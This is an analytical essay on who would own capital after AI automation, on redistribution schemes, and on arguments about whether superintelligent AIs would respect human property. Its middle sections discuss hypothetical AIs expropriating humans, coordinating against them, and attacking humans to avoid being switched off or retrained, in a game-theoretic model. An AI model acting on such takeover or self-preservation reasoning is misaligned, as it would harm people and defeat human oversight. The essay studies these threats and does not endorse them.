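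### Who would own the capital

Once nearly all income comes from capital, people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and for wealth at 0.75. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would therefore raise the income coefficient to about 0.75.

People own very different assets. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation. Company shares should gain much more, but the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for shares is over 0.9. Private companies are even harder to invest in, and they make up 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

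Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. South Africa's 0.63 in 2014 is the highest on record for any country. They reach 0.95 by assuming that everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same share of income, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to their wealth. If rich people save more or earn higher returns, inequality will keep growing.

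The assumption about shocks rules out expropriation, which makes it a very strong assumption over a century. If the risk of expropriation is 1% a year, a fortune has only a 37% chance of surviving that long. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to prevent the wars and revolutions that used to break up fortunes. In forecasting extreme inequality, they are therefore also forecasting that governments will keep protecting very unpopular owners.

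### Two reasons why inequality might not last

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution would become easier, as long as democracy survived. Governments now let people keep much of their income so that they will work hard and start businesses, but this reason would disappear if machines did both. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Owners would therefore find it harder to argue against high taxes, which would help people without assets.

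If a government taxes all capital income at one rate and shares the proceeds equally among everyone, the Gini coefficient falls by the same percentage as the tax rate. A 56% tax would bring it from 0.95 down to today's 0.42. This calculation assumes that owners don't respond by saving less or moving their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel think both problems would become more serious, because growth would depend on saving and robot factories could operate almost anywhere. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, he can put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, he would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

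Governments could instead tax companies where they sell, which makes the tax harder to escape by moving machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British levy on the revenue that AI companies earn in Britain, wherever their data centres are. Raising the levy to 40% reduced output to about 78% of its untaxed level, because companies supplied less AI. Revenue was 5 to 25% lower than if companies had not cut supply, but it still rose with the tax rate. The simulation caps the damage the tax can do in each period, so it can't rule out that a higher levy would raise less revenue.

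Trammell and Patel also argue that power may come from being necessary for production or from being "sufficient for destruction". AI might help many people do great damage, for example by designing a virus. Threatening such damage would be a crime today, but they think a society could find some tolerable way to give ordinary people enough power to demand a say in its laws.

In a comment on the essay, Kulveit objected that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state run on machines. He added that if the threat did work, a government would have reason to keep its population small and tightly controlled. The objection applies strongly to an automated dictatorship, but less so to a government of people, who could also be infected. Even if the threat worked on such a government, it would do little to protect property. Someone who could extort a yearly income from the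 rich could also extort one from a pensioner, and owners would probably ask the government for more surveillance.

### Three outcomes for owners

A government that no longer needed workers could honour everyone's property claims, honour only those of its allies, or take the capital for itself. Each choice would have different effects on a billionaire, a pensioner who owns shares in many listed companies through an index fund, and a person with no assets.

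If the government honoured every claim, wealth would become concentrated as Trammell and Patel describe. The billionaire would grow richer, and his share of all wealth would rise if he saved most of his income and could invest in private companies. The pensioner would probably have more money than she does today, but a shrinking share of all wealth. A person with no assets would depend on wages if there were any, and otherwise on charity or public payments. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so full protection of property could leave much of the population with nothing.

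A ruler who honoured only his allies' property claims would create something like Mexico under Díaz. The billionaire's fortune would depend on his connections. He might be safer than he is today if he supplied the army's robots, but he could lose everything if he had backed a rival. The pensioner would be useful to nobody in power. Her fund might own shares in the same companies as the ruler's friends, but the ruler could make her stake worthless by taxing small accounts or issuing new shares to his allies. The person with no assets would receive whatever the ruler thought it prudent to pay.

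The third possibility is that the state would own all the capital. Trammell and Patel note that this wouldn't require central planning, since state-owned AI companies could still compete. They ask why anyone would keep private property in an automated economy except to spread power, since the state could run the capital as one large fund and share the income equally. Under equal sharing, the billionaire would lose nearly everything, the person with no assets would gain most, and the pensioner would gain or lose depending on whether her fund had paid more than the public income. But all three would depend on whoever controlled the state, who might not keep sharing the income equally.

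| | Every claim honoured | Only allies' claims honoured | Capital centralised in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire | Keeps his fortune, which may grow faster than the economy | Keeps it if the rulers want his support | Loses it, perhaps with some compensation |
| Pensioner with an index fund | Becomes richer but owns a smaller share | Probably loses most of her income | Receives a public income instead of dividends |
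| Person with no assets | Depends on charity or public payments | Gets what the rulers choose to give | Gains most if the state shares equally |

A government could also collect the income from capital without changing who legally owns it. Growiec and colleagues observe that a tax of nearly 100% on capital income, paid out equally, gives everyone the same income as dividing the capital itself equally. Billionaires would still legally own their shares, but the government would in effect have expropriated them.

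### Whether buying assets now would help

Some people who expect AI to replace labour conclude that they should buy assets while they still earn wages. In one version of the argument, money will soon buy far more. A rich investor now has to find talented people and persuade them to work for him, but in future he could run as many copies of a talented AI system as he could afford. People without money would lose their best way of catching up, so those who started rich would stay ahead.

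The argument is persuasive if property stays secure, but the choice of assets matters. A mortgage on an ordinary house would be a poor investment if Trammell and Patel are right. Shares in AI companies might do well at first and later earn less than shares in the companies that own the computers, as Growiec and colleagues' model implies. People who buy an index fund don't have to choose between companies, but the fund leaves out private ones.

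Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this last problem, using figures that are illustrations rather than estimates. In the example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves an ordinary household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Shares in listed AI companies are a useful but incomplete protection. Their dividends more than triple, but the household can't buy the private companies that gain most. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends, so late buyers pay heavily for the protection. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface warns that one proposition, about blocking AI development, is wrong as written.

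Even a small fund could grow large if returns were high enough. Suppose a saver has $100,000 that earns 25% a year, and she spends 5% of the fund each year. The fund will grow by 20% a year to about $620,000 after ten years, when she can spend $31,000 a year. But if the chance of losing the fund is 5% each year, she has a 40% chance of losing it before then. Saving twice as much would double her income if she kept the fund, but would not reduce the risk of losing it.

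A worker's savings would help her most if the government enforced everyone's property claims but paid little to people without assets. If it paid everyone a generous income, she wouldn't need her savings, and if it enforced only its allies' claims, she would probably lose them. Spreading her savings across several countries would protect her against one bad government, but her holdings abroad would depend on governments with even less reason to care about her. Buying assets now is therefore a reasonable way to protect against losing a wage, but it doesn't protect against a government that stops enforcing ordinary people's claims.

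### Which redistribution schemes need a lasting promise

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals for sharing income after AI replaces labour by how much control they give citizens over capital. Philanthropy, at one end, gives them none. A universal basic income pays everyone cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns investments and distributes the income, and with universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly. At the other end, citizens would also get "kill switches", devices that could stop or destroy some of the machines they owned.

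The proposals also differ in what has to last for people to keep receiving an income:

| Scheme | What has to last |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners' willingness to give, and the state's protection of their wealth |
| Universal basic income | Every later government's willingness to collect taxes and pay citizens |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state's willingness to share, and foreign states' respect for the fund's holdings |
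| Universal basic capital | Enforcement of citizens' share titles, and limits on taxing their dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens' physical control of the switches |

A basic income depends most directly on a promise, because a government can end it by not making the next payment. The government could also keep the payment the same while the economy grew. If growth were 30% a year, the payment would fall by 93% relative to average income in ten years. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer need their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this would give the state economic power over the people who were supposed to control it.

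Trammell and Ho describe one way payments might continue even if workers were no longer needed. Today, if a rich person cheats on his taxes, other rich people in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. They go along with this because they would be punished too if they cheated. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but it could also collapse if the rich came to expect one another to stop paying.

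When citizens own shares directly, a government that breaks its promise to them has to seize the shares or tax the dividends, which is more visible than reducing a payment. Their income also grows with the capital stock. But Growiec and colleagues point out that citizens mustn't be able to sell their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again, as happened when Japan's samurai sold their bonds. A citizen who can't sell her shares can't move that wealth abroad. She would also need courts and a share register, like any other shareholder, so universal basic capital would protect her much better against unemployment than against a hostile state.

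Kill switches would depend least on courts. Trammell and Ho compare using one to a strike, because it would stop production until the owner's demands were met. Stopping one person's machines would hardly affect a large economy, so citizens would have to act together. Each would lose income while her machines stood idle. The government could also disconnect the switches or build machines without them. Trammell and Ho accept that devices for destroying infrastructure would be very dangerous, and offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go.

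Timing could matter as much as the choice of scheme. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, urges governments to pass such laws before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But later governments would still have to keep collecting the tax and sharing the proceeds. Early laws would protect citizens better if they gave them some control over the machines while governments still needed their work and votes. A later government would then have to take that control away before it could safely stop paying them.

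## Arguments about whether superintelligent systems would honour human claims

A government that controlled obedient machines would still consist of people, who have friends and relatives among the citizens and may believe that theft is wrong. Superintelligent systems with their own goals might have no such ties or beliefs. Several writers argue that they would respect human property anyway, for selfish reasons like those that have restrained rulers. These arguments apply to AIs that keep the same goals over time and can use wealth to pursue them.

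### Law instead of shared values

In a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values and more about whether robots and people live under the same law. Strangers with very different tastes and religions can already live together because the law settles their disputes. Hanson thought this could still work once robots were far more capable than people. He compared humanity to a retiree choosing a country to live in. She has few skills to sell, so she mainly needs a country that will respect her savings. If robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

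Hanson's argument depends largely on humans and AIs sharing the same law, so it needs a reason why AIs would not make a separate rule for humans. A retired German who owns a flat in Portugal is fairly safe, because a Portuguese court that let someone take her flat would make Portuguese owners nervous too. But states also make separate rules for outsiders. Some forbid foreigners to buy land, and Kuwait denies its foreign workers a vote.

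### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AIs should be free to earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose from a rebellion. He argues that an AI that helped to rob humans would weaken the rules that protect its own wealth, and might be robbed next.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where he estimates that all property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi accepts that sympathy for Alaskans is part of what stops them, but he thinks the main obstacle is that everyone else would fear for their own property, and would work and invest less. The arithmetic supports him. If some 340 million people divided Alaska's property, each would get about $3,000. Since $1 trillion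 is less than 1% of what American households own, a 1% fall in the value of everyone else's property would wipe out the gain.

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Assadi applied this reasoning to AIs. He asked the host, Daniel Filan, to imagine an economy in which humans do no useful work but three groups of AIs still have jobs. The A AIs are the least capable, the B AIs are better and the C AIs are the best. If the B and C AIs robbed the humans, the A AIs would see what happens to owners who stop being useful. The A AIs expect newer systems to make them obsolete too, and by then they will be living on their savings, as the humans are. They therefore have a reason to oppose the theft, and so do the B AIs, who expect to become obsolete later.

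Even AIs that could never become obsolete might hold back from taking human property. Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the best AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones 40%. After seeing the best AIs take the humans' property, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages, which could cost the best AIs more than they had taken. Filan pointed out that the best AIs would have a reason to seize the weaker AIs' computers that human conquerors don't have, because they could run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers, which are easier to wreck than land.

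A simple calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose that humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and that the AIs divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI with wealth W then has W/(1−s). If the theft sets a precedent that gives the AI a probability *q* of later losing everything, its expected wealth is W(1−q)/(1−s). The AI does better to leave the humans alone only if

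**q > s.**

If humans own 10% of all wealth, the AI refrains from stealing it only if the theft would create more than a 10% chance of losing everything. If humans own 1%, a chance of just over 1% is enough to deter it. Humans would therefore be safer from theft when they owned little, provided that the AIs expected the theft to endanger them.

Companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept everything they earned. Assadi answers that companies would learn to build AIs that willingly hand over much of their pay, which would give the companies a commercial reason to work on AI safety. Filan objected that a company able to do this could probably make its AIs respect human property directly. Assadi agreed that property rights would then matter less, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, so that people would eventually need another form of protection.

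### What happened in Russia

Assadi's main historical evidence is war communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to abolish private trade. On AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

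Economic historians give similar figures for output. In *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969), Alec Nove put large-scale industry in 1921 at 21% of its 1913 level and farm output at 60%. All industry, including small workshops, stood at 31%, so Assadi's figure fits the big factories better than industry as a whole. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income for these years and found that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than historians had thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. This supports Assadi's account, because it places more of the collapse in the years of war communism.

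It is much harder to tell how much of the collapse expropriation caused. The civil war cut Bolshevik cities off from Donets coal and Baku oil for long periods, while foreign powers blockaded the ports and epidemics spread. Peasants did sow less grain once they expected officials to take the surplus, the effect Assadi has in mind. In 1921 the government replaced these seizures with a tax and allowed private trade again. Output began to recover, but most of the fighting had also ended by then. Harrison and Markevich found in *Russia's Real National Income* (2010) that the damage from the civil war nevertheless persisted.

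Russia is also a poor guide to a world that doesn't need human labour, because the Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of their rented land for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and sold it on to the tenants who farmed it. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Farming did not collapse, and the economy grew rapidly in the following decades. The reform gave farmers more reason to invest because they now owned the land they worked.

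### Where AIs might draw the line

In a conversation with Assadi on AXRP, Filan objected that AIs that still produced something could agree to rob only owners who produced nothing, without putting any working AI in danger. Assadi replied that an AI can't count on working for ever, and that one that helped to establish a rule against unproductive owners would one day be an unproductive owner itself.

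This reply assumes that AIs keep improving long after they have overtaken people, since an AI that expected no better successor would have nothing to fear. Filan thought progress might eventually reach physical limits, though only in the distant future. He also suggested that designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, so that old systems never became useless. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves too, but human brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

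An AI would also have to care about keeping its own property once it was obsolete. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and the next version wants the same thing. The first AI loses nothing it values when the next version takes over its factories, so seeing humans lose their property gives it no reason to fear losing its own.

Assadi considers the possibility that the AIs could instead agree never to rob one another and rob only humans, but observes that most divisions between groups don't lead to war. He sees no particular reason why all AIs should unite against all humans, when mixed groups of humans and AIs might oppose one another. He thinks AIs would be more likely to unite if people denied them rights, and cites slave revolts in Haiti and ancient Rome that led to massacres of free people.

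The history of the Cherokee suggests that such a line can hold for a long time. When Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, white farmers had little reason to think that their own farms would be next. Assadi argues that the seizure was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other Native nations less willing to negotiate and led to costlier wars. But the seizure frightened other Native people, not white owners. The Alaska example is convincing because any American can imagine a majority turning on their own state. AIs would be in the white farmers' position, since they could no more become human than the farmers could become Cherokee.

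Filan noted that people kill pigs without worrying that more capable AIs might follow their example. Assadi replied that humans, unlike pigs, can understand an offer and respect a rule in return. He compared humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand Amazon's contracts and software but whose property Amazon leaves alone. However, a court would punish Amazon for taking the man's cart, so the comparison shows only that a weak owner can be safe when someone stronger than both sides enforces the law. Amazon might take the cart if it ran the court.

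### The dispossession of the Tasmanians

Assadi accepts that at least one people lost everything in a way that probably served its conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and on his account its small population gradually lost many skills. British colonists arrived in 1803 and took the hunting grounds for their sheep. After years of killings on both sides, the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island in the early 1830s, where most died. Assadi attributes this outcome to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. He adds that the British had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

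Some historians would dispute the last point. The government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, spent years negotiating with the remaining Tasmanian groups. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that they stopped fighting in return for promises, which the government then broke. If he is right, the two sides could make a deal, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce it. The claim that Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire is also doubtful, as Assadi notes.

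Assadi expects AIs to behave differently because they would first spend years earning wages and signing contracts under human law. His argument requires AIs to overtake people gradually. Early in 2026, he gave a 5 to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software ever faster without new chips. A single system far ahead of all others would face no threat from other AIs and would be almost certain to win a fight against humans, so under the attack condition no plausible consequence of losing would deter it. On AXRP, Assadi guessed that the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster would be about 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

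### AIs that act as one

AIs would also stop fearing one another if they could make unbreakable promises. They could then divide human property once and agree never to rob an AI. Assadi thinks even perfectly rational AIs would find this difficult. Each would have secrets it could not reveal without weakening its position, and none could be sure the others would keep their word when circumstances changed. Showing each other their internal workings would not prove much, because neural networks are too opaque. If they jointly built a "treaty bot" to enforce the agreement, one of them could hide a flaw in it.

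The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent systems would overcome such problems and cooperate with one another while leaving humans out. Filan suggested they might do this by running accurate simulations of one another before making a deal. Evidence from today's AI systems can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns systems far more capable than any that exist. But Assadi's argument is awkward because it depends on AIs being good enough at coordinating to maintain a system of property, but not good enough to exclude people from it.

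Poor coordination among AIs is also dangerous. On AXRP, Filan imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate someone, and worried that one theft would make the next more likely. If 100 AIs face this choice independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Assadi replied that the other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have stopped the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. But the United States joined in that theft because its voters wanted the land.

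### Taking only a part

AIs could press humans to give up most of their land in exchange for food and medicine, rather than seizing everything they own. Assadi discussed Thomas Jefferson's similar policy of pressing Native nations to adopt modern farming and then give up the land they no longer needed for hunting, perhaps 90% of it, in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale", and accepted that it made economic sense for the United States without claiming that it was just. If AIs made such a deal with humans, other owners might find it less alarming than a robbery, because the humans would be paid.

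Taxes could achieve the same result under a general law. Suppose people own land that earns 100 a year in rent, while AIs hold nearly all their wealth in computers and factories. An 80% tax on rent would apply to every landowner, but it would leave the humans with 20 a year. An AI that owns no land would have little reason to fear for its computers. Economists also think land taxes do unusually little harm to production, because nobody can respond by making less land. The economic collapse on which Assadi relies would therefore probably not follow.

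Other rules could also be neutral as written but harm humans. AIs could require owners to use a resource themselves or lose it, as the Californian gold camps did, or let companies issue cheap new shares only to their workers. A retired AI might object to either rule, so AIs' fear of losing their own property next would still offer some protection. But that fear protects owners much better against open robbery than against a series of small changes, each of which most AIs could accept.

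### Objections to treating property as fixed

When Trammell and Patel forecast that capital could receive nearly all income, they assumed that owners would keep their claims. Several critics attacked this assumption. Yudkowsky objected that property rights under human law are not laws of physics, and asked why a superintelligent system would care about them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it makes little sense to assume people would stay in charge of AIs that do everything better than they do. He reasoned that owners who let AIs make their decisions would do better than those who didn't, so competition would push everyone to give up control.

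Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has made the related criticism that economists' models vary the amounts of capital and labour but keep today's institutions fixed. Most of these models treat AIs as property. If AIs could own things themselves, or run the courts, forecasters would have to explain why human claims would still count.

A forecast that assumes property survives can still be useful, as long as readers remember the assumption. The objections are also less damaging to Hanson and Assadi, who do give reasons why AIs might care about human law. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the simpler hope that AIs will spare people because people need so little. He pointed out that a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny fraction of his fortune. That comparison is about gifts, which cost the giver money and bring him nothing. If stealing from humans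 endangered an AI's own property, humanity's small share would be a reason not to steal, because the AI would gain so little.

### A game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein also propose that AIs should own property, but they expect trade to prevent conflict. They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, which would stop the AI from achieving those goals. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack, which means trying to disable the other side permanently, or ignore the other side and pursue their own aims. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

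| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs therefore attack in either case, and the humans do so for the same reason. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

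Salib and Goldstein considered whether a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans would still make the AIs work for them but would give up some of their own gains to treat them somewhat better. The AIs must get a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and the humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack leaves only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AIs would also doubt that humans would go on honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

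Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI could design a vaccine, and humans could pay it with computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side if courts enforce the contract. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by trading than by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs would need the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have.

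Even in the model, trade doesn't guarantee peace. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. War therefore remains possible if the two sides distrust each other.

The figure of 1,667 exchanges also leaves out interest, which matters more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. At an interest rate of 5% a year, future trade is worth more than 5,000 today only if it brings in more than 250 a year, or about 84 exchanges. At 30%, which might be normal in a very fast-growing economy, it has to bring in more than 1,500 a year. If trade brings in less than the required amount, an attack yields more, however long the two sides could have kept trading.

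The result therefore depends on how much humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful for longer than most people expect, because AIs would gain by leaving their least valuable tasks to people. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research or inspect 20 machines an hour, while a person can inspect two. The AI would lose $100 of research by inspecting two machines itself, so it gains by paying a person $50 to inspect them. But the person's wage depends on AI time being scarce. If anyone could run another equally capable AI for $1 an hour, two inspections would cost 10 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that.

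Yudkowsky further objects that the theory of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking. European settlers could gain from trade with Native Americans and still gain more by taking their land. Someone whose work is worth 10 cents an hour, and who lives on land worth thousands of dollars, is in danger from anyone who can safely take the land. People could offer to rent out their land and computers instead of selling their labour. But an AI that can take a computer has no need to rent it, so people can earn rent only if something else protects their property.

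Salib and Goldstein apply their model to AIs of moderate power, for which a war against humans would be risky. They accept that much stronger systems might neither need nor fear people. Assadi's argument is meant to cover that case. He told Filan that he does not assume AIs will want to hire humans, and that humans could be pure rentiers. In his account, the AIs restrain one another, so human property could stay safe after human labour became worthless, but only if the AIs never agreed on a rule that exposed humans alone to expropriation.

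### Losing ground without theft

People could lose most of their economic power even if AIs never stole anything. On AXRP, Assadi said he expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn. Beren Millidge, who compared humanity's future to the decline of landed families like those in Britain, also argues that independent AIs would accumulate their own capital. In their September 2026 paper on redistribution, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka consider a dual economy in which human and AI economies grow side by side. Taxes within the human economy could distribute its income more equally but would not increase humanity's share of the total.

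Suppose that AIs begin with 1% of all wealth and humans with 99%, and that AI wealth grows by 20% a year and human wealth by 5%. The ratio of AI to human wealth then rises by a factor of 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, each year.

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Humans' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 87% |
| 30 | 4.3 times | 64% |
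| 40 | 7.0 times | 32% |
| 50 | 11.5 times | 11% |
| 60 | 18.7 times | 3% |

For the first 20 years, people might hardly notice the dilution, since they would be much richer and still own most of the world's wealth. After about 34 years, AIs would own more than people. By then, people could find it hard to change the rules in their favour.

Humans' share of wealth could shrink even if they invest as well as AIs do. Suppose both groups earn 20% a year, but people spend three-quarters of their returns on living while AIs reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 20%. Holding a fund that tracked the whole economy would not prevent this, because the gap comes from what people spend. People could slow the decline by saving more, but those who live off their investments would still have to spend some of their returns.

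Whether dilution would make people worse off depends partly on what they need to buy. Many goods would become cheaper, but land and energy might not. If AIs bought land for data centres and solar panels, its price could rise as fast as their wealth. After 20 years, a person without land would then have 2.7 times as much money, but land would cost 38 times as much, so she could buy only 7% as much. A family that owned its house and fields would be safer, unless land taxes rose with the price.

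Dilution would make people less tempting to rob, because each AI would gain little from robbing them. It would also leave people with less influence over the police and courts. If a flat tax on wealth funded these, humans would pay 99% of the cost at the start and 11% after 50 years.

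## What governments, voters and markets do now

Nobody can yet observe an automated state or a superintelligent system deciding whose property to respect. But governments already hold valuable property whose owners can't defend it, voters decide how heavily to tax the very rich, and investors put prices on claims that will pay out decades from now.

### Russia's reserves in Belgium

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank kept much of its reserves abroad. Within days, the EU and its allies banned transactions with these assets. *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, 2025) puts the amount at about €210 billion in the EU and nearly €300 billion worldwide. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian depository that keeps records of who owns securities, much as DTC does in the United States. Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian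 state assets in September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026).

Russia has no practical way to recover this money by force, and Ukraine badly needs it. Yet in almost five years the EU has not confiscated the reserves, only taken income from them. Most of the reserves were bonds, which have since matured into cash. Euroclear is not allowed to pay this cash to the Russian bank, so it deposits the cash and earns interest. The assets generated €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and since July 2024 Euroclear has passed €8 billion of such income to the EU to support Ukraine.

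The EU justifies this in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) on the grounds that the Russian bank still owns its claim on Euroclear, but not the cash that has built up because of the freeze. The EU therefore holds that it owes Russia no interest, even after the freeze ends. At an interest rate of 3%, a claim to 100 paid ten years late without interest is worth 74 today, and one paid twenty years late is worth 55.

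The conditions for release weaken the claim further. Russia must end the war, stop threatening the EU's economy and pay Ukraine enough to rebuild. Rebuilding is estimated to cost almost three times the value of the Russian assets Euroclear holds, so Russia might have to pay far more than it would get back.

Until December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets was an ordinary sanction that all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so any one government could have released the money by refusing. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes how the EU avoided this risk by using a treaty article meant for economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority. The new freeze has no expiry date, although the European Commission must review it every year. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly warned that it should not become a precedent for getting round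 national vetoes. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy and that deciding it by majority breaches the EU's treaties.

According to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), a Moscow court ruled for Russia's central bank in its dispute with Euroclear in May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. EU law forbids enforcing such a judgment in the EU. It has more force in Russia, and Euroclear set aside €162 million in the first nine months of the year for claims in Russian courts. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports that the bank is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the freeze.

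### Why the EU has not seized the reserves

Opponents of seizing Russian state assets rely partly on law. Customary international law protects the property of foreign states, and measures against a state that breaks the law are supposed to be temporary and reversible. Supporters answer that Russia's violation permits a stronger response. Caprile and her coauthors also list practical fears. Russia could retaliate against Western companies, the EU would lose a bargaining chip in peace talks, and the European Central Bank has warned that other central banks might stop holding euros.

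The last fear could restrain a selfish government. Countries that use the euro owe about €14 trillion. If a seizure raised the interest on this debt by a tenth of a percentage point, it would eventually cost them roughly €14 billion a year, and in about fifteen years they would have paid as much as they had seized. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large. The Kyiv School of Economics found no structural shift away from Western currencies after the freeze, and the euro's share of global reserves stayed at about 20%. But investors may find a seizure more alarming than a freeze, and they have few other places to keep such large sums.

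In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to lend frozen Russian money to Ukraine and decided to borrow €90 billion themselves, as Belga News Agency's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reports. Belgium had been the most prominent opponent because it would face the lawsuits. The Russian assets make up less than half a percent of the €46 trillion that Euroclear, a Belgian depository, holds for its clients.

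The question returned a year later when Ukraine needed more money. In The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026), a Euroclear director complains that no proposal explains how member states would cover the risks. The Commission proposed borrowing another €45 billion for 2027. The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that a summit ended on 27 November without agreement, though 24 governments supported the loan. EU leaders planned to try again in mid-December. They have reserved the right to use the Russian assets if Russia pays no reparations.

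The case shows that governments may leave an enemy's property formally intact even when they could easily take it. It is less reassuring for an owner who lives on the income, because the EU has kept the income for itself. The EU has held back largely because it needs other people's money. A government that could finance itself from its own machines would have no lenders to frighten, although it might still want to avoid retaliation or believe that seizure was illegal.

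### The American government as a shareholder

Governments can also gain a share of technology companies' wealth through a bargain that the company finds hard to refuse. In August 2025 the United States acquired nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants that an earlier administration had already awarded. The Irish Times' *Trump says Intel has agreed to give US government a 10% stake* (2025) valued a 10% stake at roughly $10 billion.

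The deal came two weeks after President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) draws on documents from a shareholder's lawsuit. They describe a call in which a Commerce Department official told Intel that this was not a negotiation. He warned that refusing would have consequences he could not predict, and asked the board to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel and the department maintain that the deal was legal.

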